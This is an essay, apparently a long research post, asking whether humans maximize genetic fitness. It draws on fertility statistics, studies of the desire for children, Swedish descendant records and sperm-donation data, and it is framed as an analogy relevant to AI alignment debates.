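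Taiwan may be an example. Between 2015 and 2025, annual births there fell from 213,598 to 107,812, while the number of registered pets rose from 123,090 to 251,926. These figures come from a Taiwanese academic's analysis of official statistics, reported by Lee Won-yul in the Korean newspaper *Herald Business* (2026). The academic thinks pets have become central members of Taiwanese families. The figures don't show that pets are replacing children, since people who had already decided against children may find it easier to keep a pet. But if pets satisfy some of the desire to nurture, they resemble sucralose, which satisfies the desire for sweetness without providing the calories of sugar, though the effect of pets is weaker.

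### The longing for a baby

Foragers have some control over births. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a 2025 review, describes how !Kung mothers in the Kalahari Desert carry their children for longer in areas with many predators, which postpones the next conception. Where people can influence the timing of a birth, wanting a baby at a good moment could raise their fitness, so selection might have produced a wish for a baby in addition to sexual desire. Rotkirch, a Finnish population researcher, argues that the bodies and minds of young women in particular have evolved to be extremely sensitive to the timing of childbearing.

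Some women report a powerful longing for children. In a 2007 paper by Rotkirch, one Finnish woman described "a painful longing in my whole being". Rotkirch told Salon in 2012 that the urge seems to be strongest in the late twenties, though some women have felt it since their early teens.

Interviews like these can't show how common the feeling is. Bet On It's *Baby Fever* discusses a survey that asked 1,560 Finns whether they had felt a strong wish for a child of their own. Among respondents in their twenties, more than two-thirds of the women but fewer than half of the men had felt it.

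The longing also seems to have less effect on what men do. *Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation* (Rotkirch, Väisänen and colleagues, 2011) used Finnish surveys to compare the sexes, and found men were less likely than women to report that the longing had resulted in a child. About a third of men said they first felt it when they were already trying for a baby, so it can't have been their original reason for trying. Rotkirch and colleagues suggest that men's longing may help keep a couple trying and prepare the man for fatherhood.

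Brase and Brase (2012), in *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making*, investigated where the longing comes from. Kansas State University (2011), where Gary Brase is a psychologist, described the three explanations they considered:

- Society teaches people, especially women, that they ought to want children.
- The longing is a by-product of tenderness. Someone sees a cute baby, wants to look after it, and so wants one of her own.
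- The longing is an adaptation in its own right, an emotional signal that helps to regulate when people have children.

To test the idea that society teaches people to want babies, researchers asked 80 college students how often they wanted a child and how strongly they identified with gender roles. According to Time, gender roles were a poor predictor of the desire, and tenderness didn't fully explain it either. Gary Brase told Live Science that women felt the desire less often as they grew older and as they had children, whereas men tended to feel it more often with age.

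This gives some support for a distinct desire, but it isn't strong evidence that the desire is an adaptation. Eighty students are a small sample, and a questionnaire about gender roles would miss other social influences, such as having several friends with new babies. The tenderness explanation is also hard to distinguish from the evolutionary one, because the sight of a baby might well trigger an evolved signal too.

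If women's longing for children fades as they have them, it differs from a wish for as many descendants as possible, though tiredness may explain some of the decline. The Finnish question about a child of one's own also doesn't distinguish wanting a genetic child from wanting a child to bring up. The surveys therefore support the claim that many people want a child, and not only sex, but they don't show whether that wish fits the component reading or the correlate reading.

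### How many children do people have, and how many do they want?

Demographers usually measure births by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she had children at the current rate for women of that age. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. It also puts the rate below 2.1, the level usually required to keep a population constant, in more than half of all countries and areas.

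The true world figure may be slightly lower. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* summarizes a 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They calculate from recent birth registrations that the 2026 rate is at most 2.19 births per woman, below the UN's projection of 2.23. They also estimate that the world currently needs a rate of 2.20 to replace its population, because mortality and the ratio of boys to girls differ between countries. They acknowledge that the difference between 2.19 and 2.20 is small and subject to measurement error.

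Several countries are far below that level, and many of them are not rich. The figures below come from Lee, Space Daily and Qazinform.

| Country | Births per woman | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | 0.695 | 2025 |
| South Korea | 0.80 | 2025 |
| Thailand | 0.87 | 2025 |
| Colombia | 1.01 | 2025 |
| Iran | 1.35 | 2025 |
| Tunisia | 1.45 | 2024 |
| Mexico | 1.51 | 2025 |

A rate below 1 implies a lot of childlessness. If Taiwanese women had children at the 2025 rates throughout their lives, at least 30% would have none, even if no mother had more than one child. If mothers averaged 1.5 children, more than half of women would be childless. The real share may turn out lower, because the fertility rate drops temporarily when women delay having children, and some who are childless now will become mothers in their late thirties.

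People may have few children because they don't want more, or because something prevents them from having the number they want. The United Nations' population agency, UNFPA (2025), commissioned a survey of about 14,000 people in 14 countries. Around one in five expected not to have the number of children they wanted. Most of these people expected to have fewer, though some expected to have more. Economic barriers were the most common obstacle, named by 39 per cent of respondents (UN News, 2025).

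According to GMA News, the survey also found that 32% of women had experienced an unintended pregnancy, and 23% had wanted a child at a time when they couldn't have one. *The "real fertility crisis"?*, an article by the campaign group Population Connection, complains that the press concentrated on people with too few children and neglected the unintended pregnancies. Those pregnancies are also relevant to the question of motive, because even where contraception exists, sexual desire still produces some children nobody set out to have, and their parents may love them as much as planned ones.

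The gap between wanted and actual children is good evidence that low birth rates don't simply reflect indifference to having children. But many people evidently want other things more than another child. Saying you would like three children also doesn't commit you to raising them, so some people who say it might choose two even if they had plenty of money. The survey compares the number of children people have with the number they want, not the number they could raise. A couple who wanted two children and had two would show no gap, even if they could have raised six.

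Money can't easily explain the whole decline. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that most of it has happened outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and less schooling. They examined housing costs, economic uncertainty, government policy, social norms and smartphones, and thought none of these was enough to explain the pattern. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes their conjecture that modernity makes "a third child expensive and childlessness cheap". If this is roughly right, the desire for children is easily outweighed when the alternatives improve.

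### Do small families leave more descendants in the end?

Having few children doesn't necessarily mean having low fitness. Two children with every advantage might produce more grandchildren than five who had to compete for food and attention. Shoshannah Tekofsky, who called humans "mediocre IGF maximizers", defended small families this way. In her comments under Soares's post, she described people who wait for a better partner, or improve their finances first, and accept that they will have fewer children.

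Such a trade-off between quantity and quality has existed in some populations. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, found evidence of one in church records covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare. Modern economies could make the trade-off steeper because, as *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains, children no longer work to help pay for their upbringing, families have fewer relatives nearby to help, and skilled work requires years of education.

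Rich people, however, should be able to afford to have many children and invest heavily in each. In 1986 Daniel Vining described the conflict between social and reproductive success as the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the attempt to explain human social behaviour by natural selection. Wealthier men had more children in many pre-industrial societies, but in modern ones this relationship has weakened or even reversed. If people generally used their resources to have as many descendants as possible, the relationship should have persisted.

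The evidence is more mixed than Vining's problem suggests. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes that wealth and status don't always go with more children in traditional societies, and that many studies have found no relationship or a negative one. In Chile, *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that women of higher social position had fewer children. But *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compared brothers and found that the men with the highest measured ability had 0.14 more children than men with an IQ of 100, while those with the lowest had 0.58 fewer. Ability isn't the same as wealth, but successful people clearly don't have fewer children everywhere. Still, an increase of 0.14 is very small for men who could probably have supported several more children.

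The remaining defence is that small families leave more descendants in the long run. A small family's wealth might accumulate over several generations until the couple's great-grandchildren outnumbered those of a couple who started with more children. Much of the early work on this idea was theoretical, as *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes, and few researchers had records covering enough generations to test it.

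Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, did have such records for 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, their parents, and all their registered descendants up to 2009. Those born in these years had 1.7 children each on average, or 2.3 if they had any, which implies that about a quarter had none (including those who died young).

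Small families produced more successful children. Those from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more, after adjusting for their parents' social position and other circumstances at birth. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. Most of these advantages were still detectable, though weaker, among the parents' great-grandchildren. The benefits were greatest when the parents had a high social position.

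These advantages did not lead to more descendants. Beyond the first generation, people descended from small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or marry by 40, and they did not have more children.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated the long-term fitness of each person in the original group. For every living descendant, they calculated how many more children that descendant could expect at 2009 Swedish rates, multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, and added up the results. A granddaughter (r = 1/4) who could expect 1.8 more children would add 0.45 to the total. A 70-year-old daughter would add nothing herself, though her children and grandchildren might. The total rose almost linearly with the original person's number of children, without levelling off even for the largest families. The number of children that would have maximised fitness was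 far above the average of 1.7.

People who chose to have six children may have been healthier or more suited to family life than people who chose two, so we can't use the Swedish records to work out exactly what would have happened if a couple with two children had had four more. But the defence holds only if six children would have produced fewer grandchildren than two. For that to happen, each of the six would need to have, on average, less than a third as many children as each of the two would have had. The records show no sign of a drop that large.

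The results come from one generation in one part of Sweden, where a strong welfare state may have protected children in large families. Large families might do worse in a poorer country without free schools. Goodman and colleagues also counted only direct descendants, so they left out any help that childless people gave their nieces and nephews. Still, it is hard to argue that Swedes were maximising their fitness by having small families when larger ones left so many more descendants.

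The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's explanation fits this evidence better. He proposes that people evolved to seek wealth and status, and to balance having children against those goals, because wealth and status used to predict how many of their children would survive and reproduce. Modern labour markets reward long and expensive preparation, while almost every child survives anyway. Parents therefore still invest heavily in each child, even though this no longer brings them more descendants. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists both this explanation and a simpler one, that contraception separated sex from reproduction and natural selection has not yet adapted people to the change.

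If Kaplan is right, love of children is one reason families are small. A mother who wants her daughter to have music lessons and a good university education needs time and money for them, and another baby would take some of both.

### Would parents trade their children's happiness for grandchildren?

Parents who say they prefer quality to quantity may not mean the kind of quality that matters to fitness. A commenter called tailcalled made this point in reply to Tekofsky, arguing that modern society is so safe that children need little extra help to survive, so parents put far more into each child than fitness would justify. Tekofsky conceded part of this. She suspected that many people who claim to be choosing quality just don't want more children enough, given what raising a child now takes, and that talking about quality is more acceptable than admitting this.

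Rob Bensinger suggested a way to separate the two meanings. If poor children with few options went on to have more children than rich ones, parents who wanted to maximise their fitness should at least be tempted to have lots of poor children, and Bensinger thought it would be very strange if they reacted with revulsion. He also asked whether making children less happy, less intelligent or less psychologically stable would ever increase their expected number of offspring. If so, parents who wanted "lots of kids" could reveal whether they cared only about having descendants or also about how those descendants' lives went.

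Tekofsky replied that richer parents might still be optimizing for fitness, but doing it badly because they overestimate how much their children's quality contributes to it. She also pointed to a handful of Dutch families who became rich 400 years ago and have stayed rich. Parents who invest in one or two children might have a small chance of founding a dynasty like that, and ordinary studies would miss such rare successes.

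The Swedish results make this reply less plausible because they show no sign that having fewer children leads to more descendants over several generations. They can't rule out a few extreme exceptions among the very rich, but most parents can't realistically expect to found a dynasty. Mistakes about fitness also don't explain Bensinger's imagined case, in which the parents know which choice will give them more grandchildren.

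Most parents would surely refuse to make a child miserable in exchange for two extra grandchildren. Their refusal would show that they value the child's happiness for its own sake, and usually more than the number of their descendants, but not that they place no value on having descendants. Many parents hope for grandchildren, and some put pressure on their children to have them. A more informative test would vary the size of the sacrifice and ask, for instance, whether parents would accept a slightly less interesting career for a daughter if it meant she would have three children instead of one. Some might well say yes, although their reason might be the pleasure of having grandchildren around.

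### Is selection now strengthening the desire for children?

Tekofsky expects human motives to match fitness better over time. Before birth control, she argues, sexual desire was a good enough proxy for reproduction. Now people who want sex but not children can have sex without having children, while those who want children still have them. If the desire for children is partly genetic, the genes that strengthen it should become more common, and after some generations nearly everyone will descend from people who wanted children, whatever their sex drive.

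This is sound as a description of how selection works, but its speed depends on how strongly people inherit the desire. Breeders of plants and animals use a simple equation to predict how much a trait will change in one generation:

R = h² × S

Here S, the selection differential, is the average of the trait among parents, counting each parent once for every child, minus the average for their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. R is the resulting change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

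Suppose, for illustration, that people want 2 children on average, but that the average is 2.3 when each person is counted once for every child they have. The selection differential, S, is then 0.3. If the heritability is 0.2, the response to selection, R, is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the next generation will want 0.06 more children than this one, other things being equal. But other things have not been equal. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate that births per woman have been falling by about 0.062 a year in the average country. With these illustrative figures, social change would cancel a generation of selection in about a year.

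In the Swedish records, family size may have been only weakly inherited in the early twentieth century, whether through genes or upbringing. People from families of seven or more had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families of one or two, and that difference could be due to chance. Higher mortality among children from large families hid some of the resemblance between parents and children. Parents also had less control over births than couples do now, so having seven children was weak evidence that they had wanted seven. Selection on the desire for children could be considerably stronger today.

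A commenter on Soares's post, averros, also argued that it makes little sense to discuss human fitness in terms of genes alone, because people also inherit ideas and customs, which evolve much more quickly. *Fertility rate falls to lowest globally* (Kao and Lee, 2026) reports that births in Taiwan fell from 134,856 in 2024 to 107,812 in 2025, a 20% drop that happened too quickly to be the result of genetic change.

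Fast cultural change can keep altering which traits selection favours, though it doesn't stop selection. Someone who has many children under one set of customs might have had none under another. Tekofsky accepts that human motives would need a few generations in a constant environment to catch up, and she doesn't expect technology to allow that. Culture can also raise birth rates. A religious community that values large families can grow quickly without genetic change, though it will lose some of that growth if its children leave.

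Even in a stable environment, selection wouldn't necessarily produce people who care about spreading their genes. Tailcalled expects it eventually would, because those who pursued fitness more directly would leave more descendants. But selection would favour any heritable trait that led to more surviving children, which could include a longing for babies, a dislike of contraception, or a tendency to forget to use it.

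## Why do so few people try to have children through sperm and egg banks?

Parents who stop at two children may be short of money, space or sleep, so their small family is weak evidence about how much they value having descendants. Donating sperm removes most of those constraints. Someone else carries, pays for and raises a child who has half the donor's genes, and the donor can still have a family of his own. Donation is therefore a better test of the propagation reading, which holds that people value the spread of their genes as such.

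Sperm banks pay donors, or at least cover their expenses, and often have trouble finding enough of them. If many people highly valued having genetic children, they would compete to donate, since a few months of minor inconvenience could give them ten or more. The banks could then charge donors a fee.

### Where the example comes from

In *Against Nature*, Pinker traces the claim that people strive to spread their genes to the sociobiology of the 1970s, and calls it "obviously, crashingly, stunningly wrong". He credits Donald Symons, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, the founders of evolutionary psychology, with showing that a gene-centred view of evolution doesn't imply it. Genes in eggs and sperm can't control behaviour directly, only help to build a mind, which then has goals of its own. The only people Pinker recognizes as really trying to spread their genes are a fertility doctor who inseminated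 patients with his own semen, the donors to a sperm bank for Nobel Prize winners, and "other weirdos". He also argued against the claim in his book *How the Mind Works* (1997).

In the debate about AI, the usual example is men who don't donate sperm. TekhneMakre, commenting on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, called the fact that banks pay donors an "extremely blatant" departure from maximizing fitness, and asked what fraction of men had even had their sperm tested. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same point about payment and adds that people compete much harder for promotions and Ivy League places than for opportunities to donate.

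### Who applies, and what happens to them

In Britain, a sperm donor normally visits a clinic once a week for three to six months, according to *Donating your sperm*, a guide from the country's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. He can claim up to £45 a visit, or more if his expenses are higher, but no other payment. He has no legal duties towards the children, who can learn his name and last known address when they turn 18. Clinics may use his sperm to create no more than ten families in the UK. Each family can have several children, and the limit may not apply to sperm sent abroad.

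The best figures on applicants come from *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men* (2023), which covers every application to the sperm bank Cryos in Denmark and the United States during 2018 and 2019. Pacey, Pennings and colleagues, who wrote the paper, all worked for Cryos or sat on its scientific advisory committee. Cryos paid about €65 to €70 per ejaculate, but only to accepted donors whose samples had passed every check. Only 444 applicants, or 3.8%, reached that stage. The rate was 6.5% in Denmark and 1.0% in the United States.

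Cryos turned away about 40% of the applicants because of their health, their semen or their answers on the first form. A larger group, 55%, withdrew, stopped replying, missed an appointment or never returned a questionnaire. More than 3,000 men filled in the online form and then didn't respond. Pacey and colleagues suggest that some of the Americans may only have wanted a free semen test.

The number of applicants isn't negligible everywhere. Almost 3,000 men a year applied to this one bank in Denmark, which has roughly a million men of the usual donor ages. At that rate, up to 8% of Danish men would apply to it at some point in their lives, if nobody applied twice. But these men expected payment, and most gave up or failed.

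Britain, where clinics can offer little money, relies heavily on foreign donors. Care Fertility's *What the UK's latest fertility statistics mean for you* reports that 57% of new sperm donors in 2024 came from overseas, up from 33% a decade earlier, partly because patients want a donor of their own ethnicity. A National Sperm Bank, set up in 2014 with the help of a government grant, recruited eight donors and closed in less than two years.

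Donating eggs is much harder than donating sperm. The HFEA's *Egg donation* describes daily hormone injections, repeated scans or blood tests, and a half-hour procedure to collect the eggs, often under sedation. In very rare cases the drugs cause a reaction that can be fatal. British donors receive £985. Cryos paid $5,000 or $5,500 per donation at its Florida clinic. *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women applying to be donors* (Pacey, Lassen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 61 applicants there, or 2.5%, had eggs frozen for use. About half of the women failed the entry criteria, which included age and weight, and another quarter dropped out. A woman could therefore have good reasons not to donate eggs even if she would quite like more genetic children, so the evidence from sperm donation is stronger.

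### How many children could a donor expect?

Consider a British father of two who could either raise a third child or apply to a sperm bank. His expected number of genetic children from applying is

chance of acceptance × number of families × children per family.

Suppose that customers fill all ten places and that each family has an average of 1.5 of his children. The 1.5 is only an assumption, but large totals occur, as the title of Progress Educational Trust's *Over 500 UK sperm donors have fathered more than ten children each* indicates. Pacey and colleagues cite a Newcastle clinic that got usable samples from 3.6% of its candidates, close to the overall rate at Cryos. With a 4% chance of acceptance, the father can expect 0.04 × 10 × 1.5 = 0.6 children.

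His chance would be better than 4% if he were determined, because the overall rate counts everyone who lost interest. The Cryos records make a rough correction possible. At each of the six stages, leave out the men who withdrew or went silent, and work out what share of the rest passed. Multiplying the six shares gives

0.81 × 0.78 × 0.32 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.92 ≈ 0.14.

A man who never withdrew would have about a 14% chance of passing if the dropouts would have passed as often as the men who stayed. Some dropouts probably left because they expected to fail, so the real figure may be lower.

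| Applicant | Chance of acceptance | Expected children if ten families use his sperm | Expected children if five do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average applicant | 4% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Applicant who never withdraws | 14% | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| Donor already accepted | 100% | 15 | 7.5 |

Raising a third child would give him one more child, compared with the 0.6 that the average applicant can expect, but it would take far more time. Six months of weekly two-hour visits come to 52 hours. Even if he had to complete all of them before hearing whether the clinic would accept him, each expected child would take about 87 hours. A parent who spends one hour a day with a child until it is 18 spends more than 6,500 hours. He could also apply and raise a third child as well.

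(Since Hamilton's method discounts help from others, one might ask whether children whom other people raise should count. They carry the donor's genes all the same, and a gene variant that made men donate would spread through them.)

The calculation is less favourable for a woman. About one in ten women who passed the first form in Florida went on to have eggs frozen, and each could donate up to six times. If every donation produced one child, a woman who passed the form could expect 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 children, but an accepted donor would have to go through the injections and egg collection six times. Most egg donations go to a single recipient, and HFEA's *Using donated eggs, sperm or embryos in treatment* notes that donors rarely reach the ten-family limit.

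### Do rejections and limits explain it?

Martin Randall, another commenter under Soares's post, looked into sperm donation and concluded that it was "not quite the slam dunk" against fitness maximization that it seemed. He found that banks accept only 1% to 10% of applicants, and that customers pass over many of those. Banks also expect men to donate regularly and to abstain from orgasm between donations, which doesn't help a man looking for a partner. TekhneMakre called these good points but still felt the case was a slam dunk.

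Randall's range fits the results from Cryos and Newcastle. Pacey and colleagues list higher acceptance rates in some places: 15% in Nigeria, 23% and 33% in two Chinese studies, and 32% in a 1989 American study. The 23% probably leaves out men who failed the basic requirements, which would inflate it.

Low acceptance rates help explain why there are few donors, but not why so few men apply or why over half of applicants drop out. The most selective American universities reject a similar share of applicants, and families still spend years and a good deal of money preparing to apply. Randall's point about payment is stronger. If only a small fraction of men are suitable, a bank may need to pay donors to attract enough applicants, even if some suitable men would donate for nothing.

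A man whom every bank rejects could also ask his relatives to donate. Thomas Kwa mentions that women could ask their male relatives. If a woman persuaded her brother to donate and he had 15 children that way, they would add as much to her inclusive fitness as seven or eight children of her own. A donor-conceived grandchild is as closely related to its grandmother as any other grandchild, yet presumably hardly any of the many mothers who press their sons to start a family also press them to donate sperm.

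Legal limits restrict how many children a donor can have, but a limit of ten families still allows far more children than most people raise. People who badly wanted to spread their genes would queue to donate up to the limit and campaign to raise it. The HFEA, however, says it chose ten because consultation showed that donors and donor-conceived people were comfortable with that number, and a donor may set a lower limit.

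A rich woman could get around the limits on donation by paying surrogates to carry embryos made from her eggs. Ben Pace suspects that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way, and he argues that fitness-maximizers would have eagerly used the technology. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that any woman who tried it would face a severe backlash and perhaps legal punishment, and that her children might suffer too. These risks are a good reason not to have a hundred children, but a poor explanation of why rich women who have completed their families so seldom use surrogates to have another two or three.

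### Do the other obstacles explain it?

The prospect of later contact with the children could be a serious deterrent, particularly for a man whose partner doesn't know about his donation. Before Britain ended donor anonymity in 2005, more than half of a group of 43 donors told researchers they would stop donating if anonymity ended. But donor numbers rose rapidly after a short decline, according to *A comparison of the characteristics, motivations, preferences and expectations of men* (Graham, Freeman and Jadva, 2019). *Are open-identity donors prepared for release of their identity?* followed up 191 Swedish egg and sperm donors 14 to 17 years after they had donated. Most were positive about contact with the children, though more than half wanted support in dealing with it. These donors had agreed to be identifiable, so men who never apply may well dread contact more.

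Embarrassment and worry about contact weaken the test, because a person could place some value on having more genetic children and still decide that donating wasn't worth the trouble. But the claim that people maximize fitness still fails, because a maximizer would accept embarrassment and being contacted eighteen years later in order to have 15 children.

Another commenter, the gears to ascension, argued that parents don't trust strangers to bring up their children well and want to pass on their ideas as well as their genes. TekhneMakre answered that fathering the children raises inclusive fitness even if the donor has no further influence on them. If the gears to ascension is right about parents, they want to bring up a child and shape its mind, and spreading their genes is at most part of their goal.

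Sperm banks are only decades old, so selection has had no time to give anybody a specific desire to use them, but people who already wanted to spread their genes wouldn't need one. They could see that a sperm bank would help. Universities are also new in evolutionary terms, and people compete fiercely to get into them because they can see that a degree leads to money and status, which they already want. Explaining the low interest in donation by its novelty therefore concedes that people are adaptation-executers, acting on motives that suited older conditions.

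### What donors say they want

Some donors do say they want to pass on their genes. Graham and colleagues surveyed 168 donors at the London Sperm Bank and 70 men who had fathered at least one child through Pride Angel, a website that connects donors with recipients. The table gives the men's median ratings of possible motives on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important).

| Motive | Sperm bank donors | Online donors |
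| --- | --- | --- |
| To help others | 5 | 5 |
| To pass on my genes | 4 | 4 |
| To have children or procreate | 4 | 4 |
| Confirmation of my own fertility | 4 | 3 |
| Financial payment | 3 | 1 |

These ratings come only from men who had donated, so they can't show how common the desire is among men in general. The researchers got replies from fewer than a third of the sperm bank donors they contacted. Men may also exaggerate their wish to help, because it sounds better than wanting money or descendants. Still, the online donors seem more likely than the sperm bank donors to want to spread their genes. Three-quarters of the online donors already had children of their own, nearly nine in ten had also donated elsewhere, and they cared little about payment.

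Pride Angel's count of 5,299 registered donors at the time may overstate how many men were eager for offspring. Of the donors who had not yet fathered a child through the site, 44% said they preferred "natural insemination", meaning sex with the recipient. Among those who had fathered one, 94% had used artificial insemination. Recipients apparently screened out many of the men who were mainly looking for sex.

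In *Experiences and attitudes of Danish men who were sperm donors*, men who had donated more than ten years earlier remembered donating as an easy student job that also let them help infertile people. *Psychological Experiences and Motivations of Oocyte Donors in Spain* found that 95% of egg donors wanted to help other women and 61% also wanted the money. According to the review *Psychosocial aspects of identity-release gamete donation*, sperm donors mention spreading their genes as a motive more often than egg donors do.

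Thirup, Skytte and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor*, interviewed 19 Danish men whom the sperm bank Cryos had rejected as donors. Passing on their genes had been a primary motive for nine of them. Some had nearly given up hope of a family. One man didn't want to be a parent, but liked the thought that a "biological heir" might come looking for him one day. A red-haired man felt a duty to stop the genes for red hair from dying out.

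The interviews are some of the best evidence that a few people value something beyond the children they know. A sperm donor doesn't expect to hold or bring up the child, so the cues that normally produce attachment can't explain why he wants one. Most of these men still seem to have wanted a person descended from them, rather than more copies of their DNA. This fits the component reading at least as well as the propagation reading. The red-haired man cared about genes, but only those for one trait, and other people's red-haired children would serve his purpose too. Tekofsky is similarly selective: she considers herself fairly close to a fitness optimizer and identifies with a "bloodline", but she doesn't regard her mediocre eyesight as part of it.

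Ten of the 19 men were very disappointed by the rejection, though often because they had already begun to think of themselves as donors. For 14 of the 19, the effect lasted only a few days or weeks. Someone whose main aim in life was to spread his genes would have taken it much harder.

### Prolific donors, doctors and rulers

A few men have gone to great lengths to have genetic children. Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, says in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a published dialogue with TekhneMakre, that some men work hard to donate sperm successfully for trivial pay or none, and that others have committed crimes that carry long prison sentences to do so. He concludes from such cases that some individuals optimize strongly for inclusive fitness, within the limits of a brain that runs on about 20 watts. He thinks such a brain can't calculate fitness explicitly and has to rely on complicated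 proxies.

The brain's limits are a good explanation for why people fail to work out which career or partner will lead to the most great-grandchildren. They hardly explain why so few men donate sperm, since any adult can understand that a man will probably have more children through ten families than through one.

The Dutch musician Jonathan Meijer is perhaps the clearest case of a man who sought to have a large number of children through sperm donation. He donated through several clinics and privately over the internet, and had fathered more than 500 children by 2023, when a court in The Hague ordered him to stop donating to new parents. He had misled parents about how many children he already had. His lawyers said he wanted to help people who couldn't otherwise have children, but that motive doesn't explain why he kept donating so far past the accepted limits when other donors were available.

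Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, said in 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children through sperm donation. He began at the request of a friend who couldn't have children, and says a doctor then told him that good donors were scarce and that he had a civic duty to continue. A Moscow clinic has since advertised free IVF with his sperm, paid for by Durov. If the advertisement is accurate, he is paying for other people to have his children, which a man who valued his genes highly would do, according to the test. But he is a billionaire, so the expense is not a great sacrifice.

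Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indianapolis, secretly used his own sperm on patients in the 1970s and 1980s and fathered more than 90 children. He received a suspended sentence for lying to investigators. Cecil Jacobson, a doctor in Virginia who did much the same, received five years in prison. Both men ran serious risks, as Cannell says, but they may have done so for reasons other than wanting offspring. A doctor who has no donor available can use his own sperm to avoid cancelling appointments and to maintain his success rate, and some men may enjoy the secret power over their patients.

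Rulers with large harems are even weaker evidence. Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, reputedly had more than 800 children. That may be close to the most a man could have without artificial insemination, but without reliable contraception, a ruler who wanted only sex and prestige would also have had a great many children. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that most tyrants didn't try to use their power to have thousands of children.

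TekhneMakre accepts that some people, though "very few", mostly or probably count as optimizing for fitness, including the most prolific sperm donors, Cline, Genghis Khan, and women who freely decide to have a dozen children. TekhneMakre does not include Elon Musk, whom Cannell had described as on course for very high fitness without consciously aiming at it. TekhneMakre grants that men like Musk show that something in people keeps track of how many offspring they have, but asks how many sperm donations Musk could make if he actually tried.

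TekhneMakre seems right that these people are rare, which is enough to answer the claim that humans in general maximize fitness, but it doesn't explain the exceptions. Meijer's behaviour is hard to explain without a strong desire for many offspring, whatever its source, so human minds can evidently contain such a desire. Most people seem to find it repellent. TekhneMakre reports revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of oneself, and thinks people's revulsion at Genghis Khan is likewise evidence of what they really care about. A person with even a mild wish for unlimited copies of their genes should find such prospects at least a little tempting.

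### How weak could the desire be?

A man's refusal of an opportunity to donate sperm puts an upper limit on how much he values having more genetic children. Suppose that, after expenses, he would put the bother of each clinic visit at £20, which comes to £520 for 26 visits. If he knew that the clinic would accept him and that he would have 15 children, and nothing else about donating troubled him, his refusal would mean that he valued each child at less than £35.

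Usually he has other worries. He may dread telling his partner, or fear that a stranger will arrive at his door in eighteen years. If he would pay £10,000 to avoid all that, his refusal shows only that he values the 15 children at less than £10,520, or about £700 each. That is far too little for someone whose overriding aim is to spread his genes, but someone who values them slightly could still refuse. The test is therefore strong evidence against maximization and much weaker evidence against a faint version of the propagation reading.

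Many men have also never considered donating, so they haven't refused to do it. This is again better evidence against a strong desire to spread their genes than against a weak one. A man who longed to spread his genes would have looked for ways to do it and found out about sperm banks long ago, whereas a man with a mild preference might never have looked.

Love of one's offspring can even be a reason not to donate. A man may feel he ought to look after any child of his, and hate the idea of having fifteen whom he will never meet and can't protect if their parents treat them badly. His refusal would count against the propagation reading, but it would fit a version of the component reading in which people care how their living offspring fare without wanting as many as possible.

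## Why would selection produce love of children and not a wish to spread genes?

A man who loves his two children and has never thought of donating sperm cares deeply about one part of his fitness and ignores the rest. Biologists, economists and writers on AI have offered several explanations for this pattern. If it comes from some peculiarity of natural selection, AI training that works differently may not reproduce it, but if almost any process of trial and correction would have led to it, AI developers should expect something similar.

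It helps to ask separately why people want so many things besides fitness and why hardly anyone also wants fitness itself. Most of the explanations answer the first question better than the second.

### Selection acts on mechanisms

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red dot on its mother's beak, and she responds by bringing up food. Neither gull has to know that this keeps the chick alive. Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, use the gulls as a simple example of mechanisms that turn information into behaviour. They argue that selection can't act directly on behaviour, just as it can't act directly on digestion. It can only favour a body with a better stomach, or a brain that responds more usefully to a red dot.

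Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, distinguishes an adaptation, which is a trait that spread because of an effect it had in the past, from an adaptive trait or action, which helps reproduction now. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it still benefits people. Stepping out of the way of a truck is adaptive, but trucks are far too recent for people to have evolved an adaptation for avoiding them. People avoid them using much older mechanisms for seeing and moving.

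Symons was criticizing researchers who studied human behaviour by counting offspring. Some of them assumed that people strive, consciously or not, to reproduce as much as possible. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) attribute this assumption to confusing the evolutionary process with the minds it produces. Selection looks a little like the pursuit of a goal, because designs that reproduce better become more common, and people then attribute the same goal to the organism. The kibbutz children who grew up together and seldom married each other were responding normally to a shared upbringing, which had indicated kinship for most of human history, rather than pursuing fitness in some obscure way.

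Parental love can likewise be an adaptation without being a means to fitness in the parent's mind.

### Why fitness is hard to aim at

Symons points out that selection can't have given men the ability to detect a woman's age directly, only to respond to features that went with age, such as skin texture. Inclusive fitness is even less visible than age, and much of it depends on what happens after a person dies.

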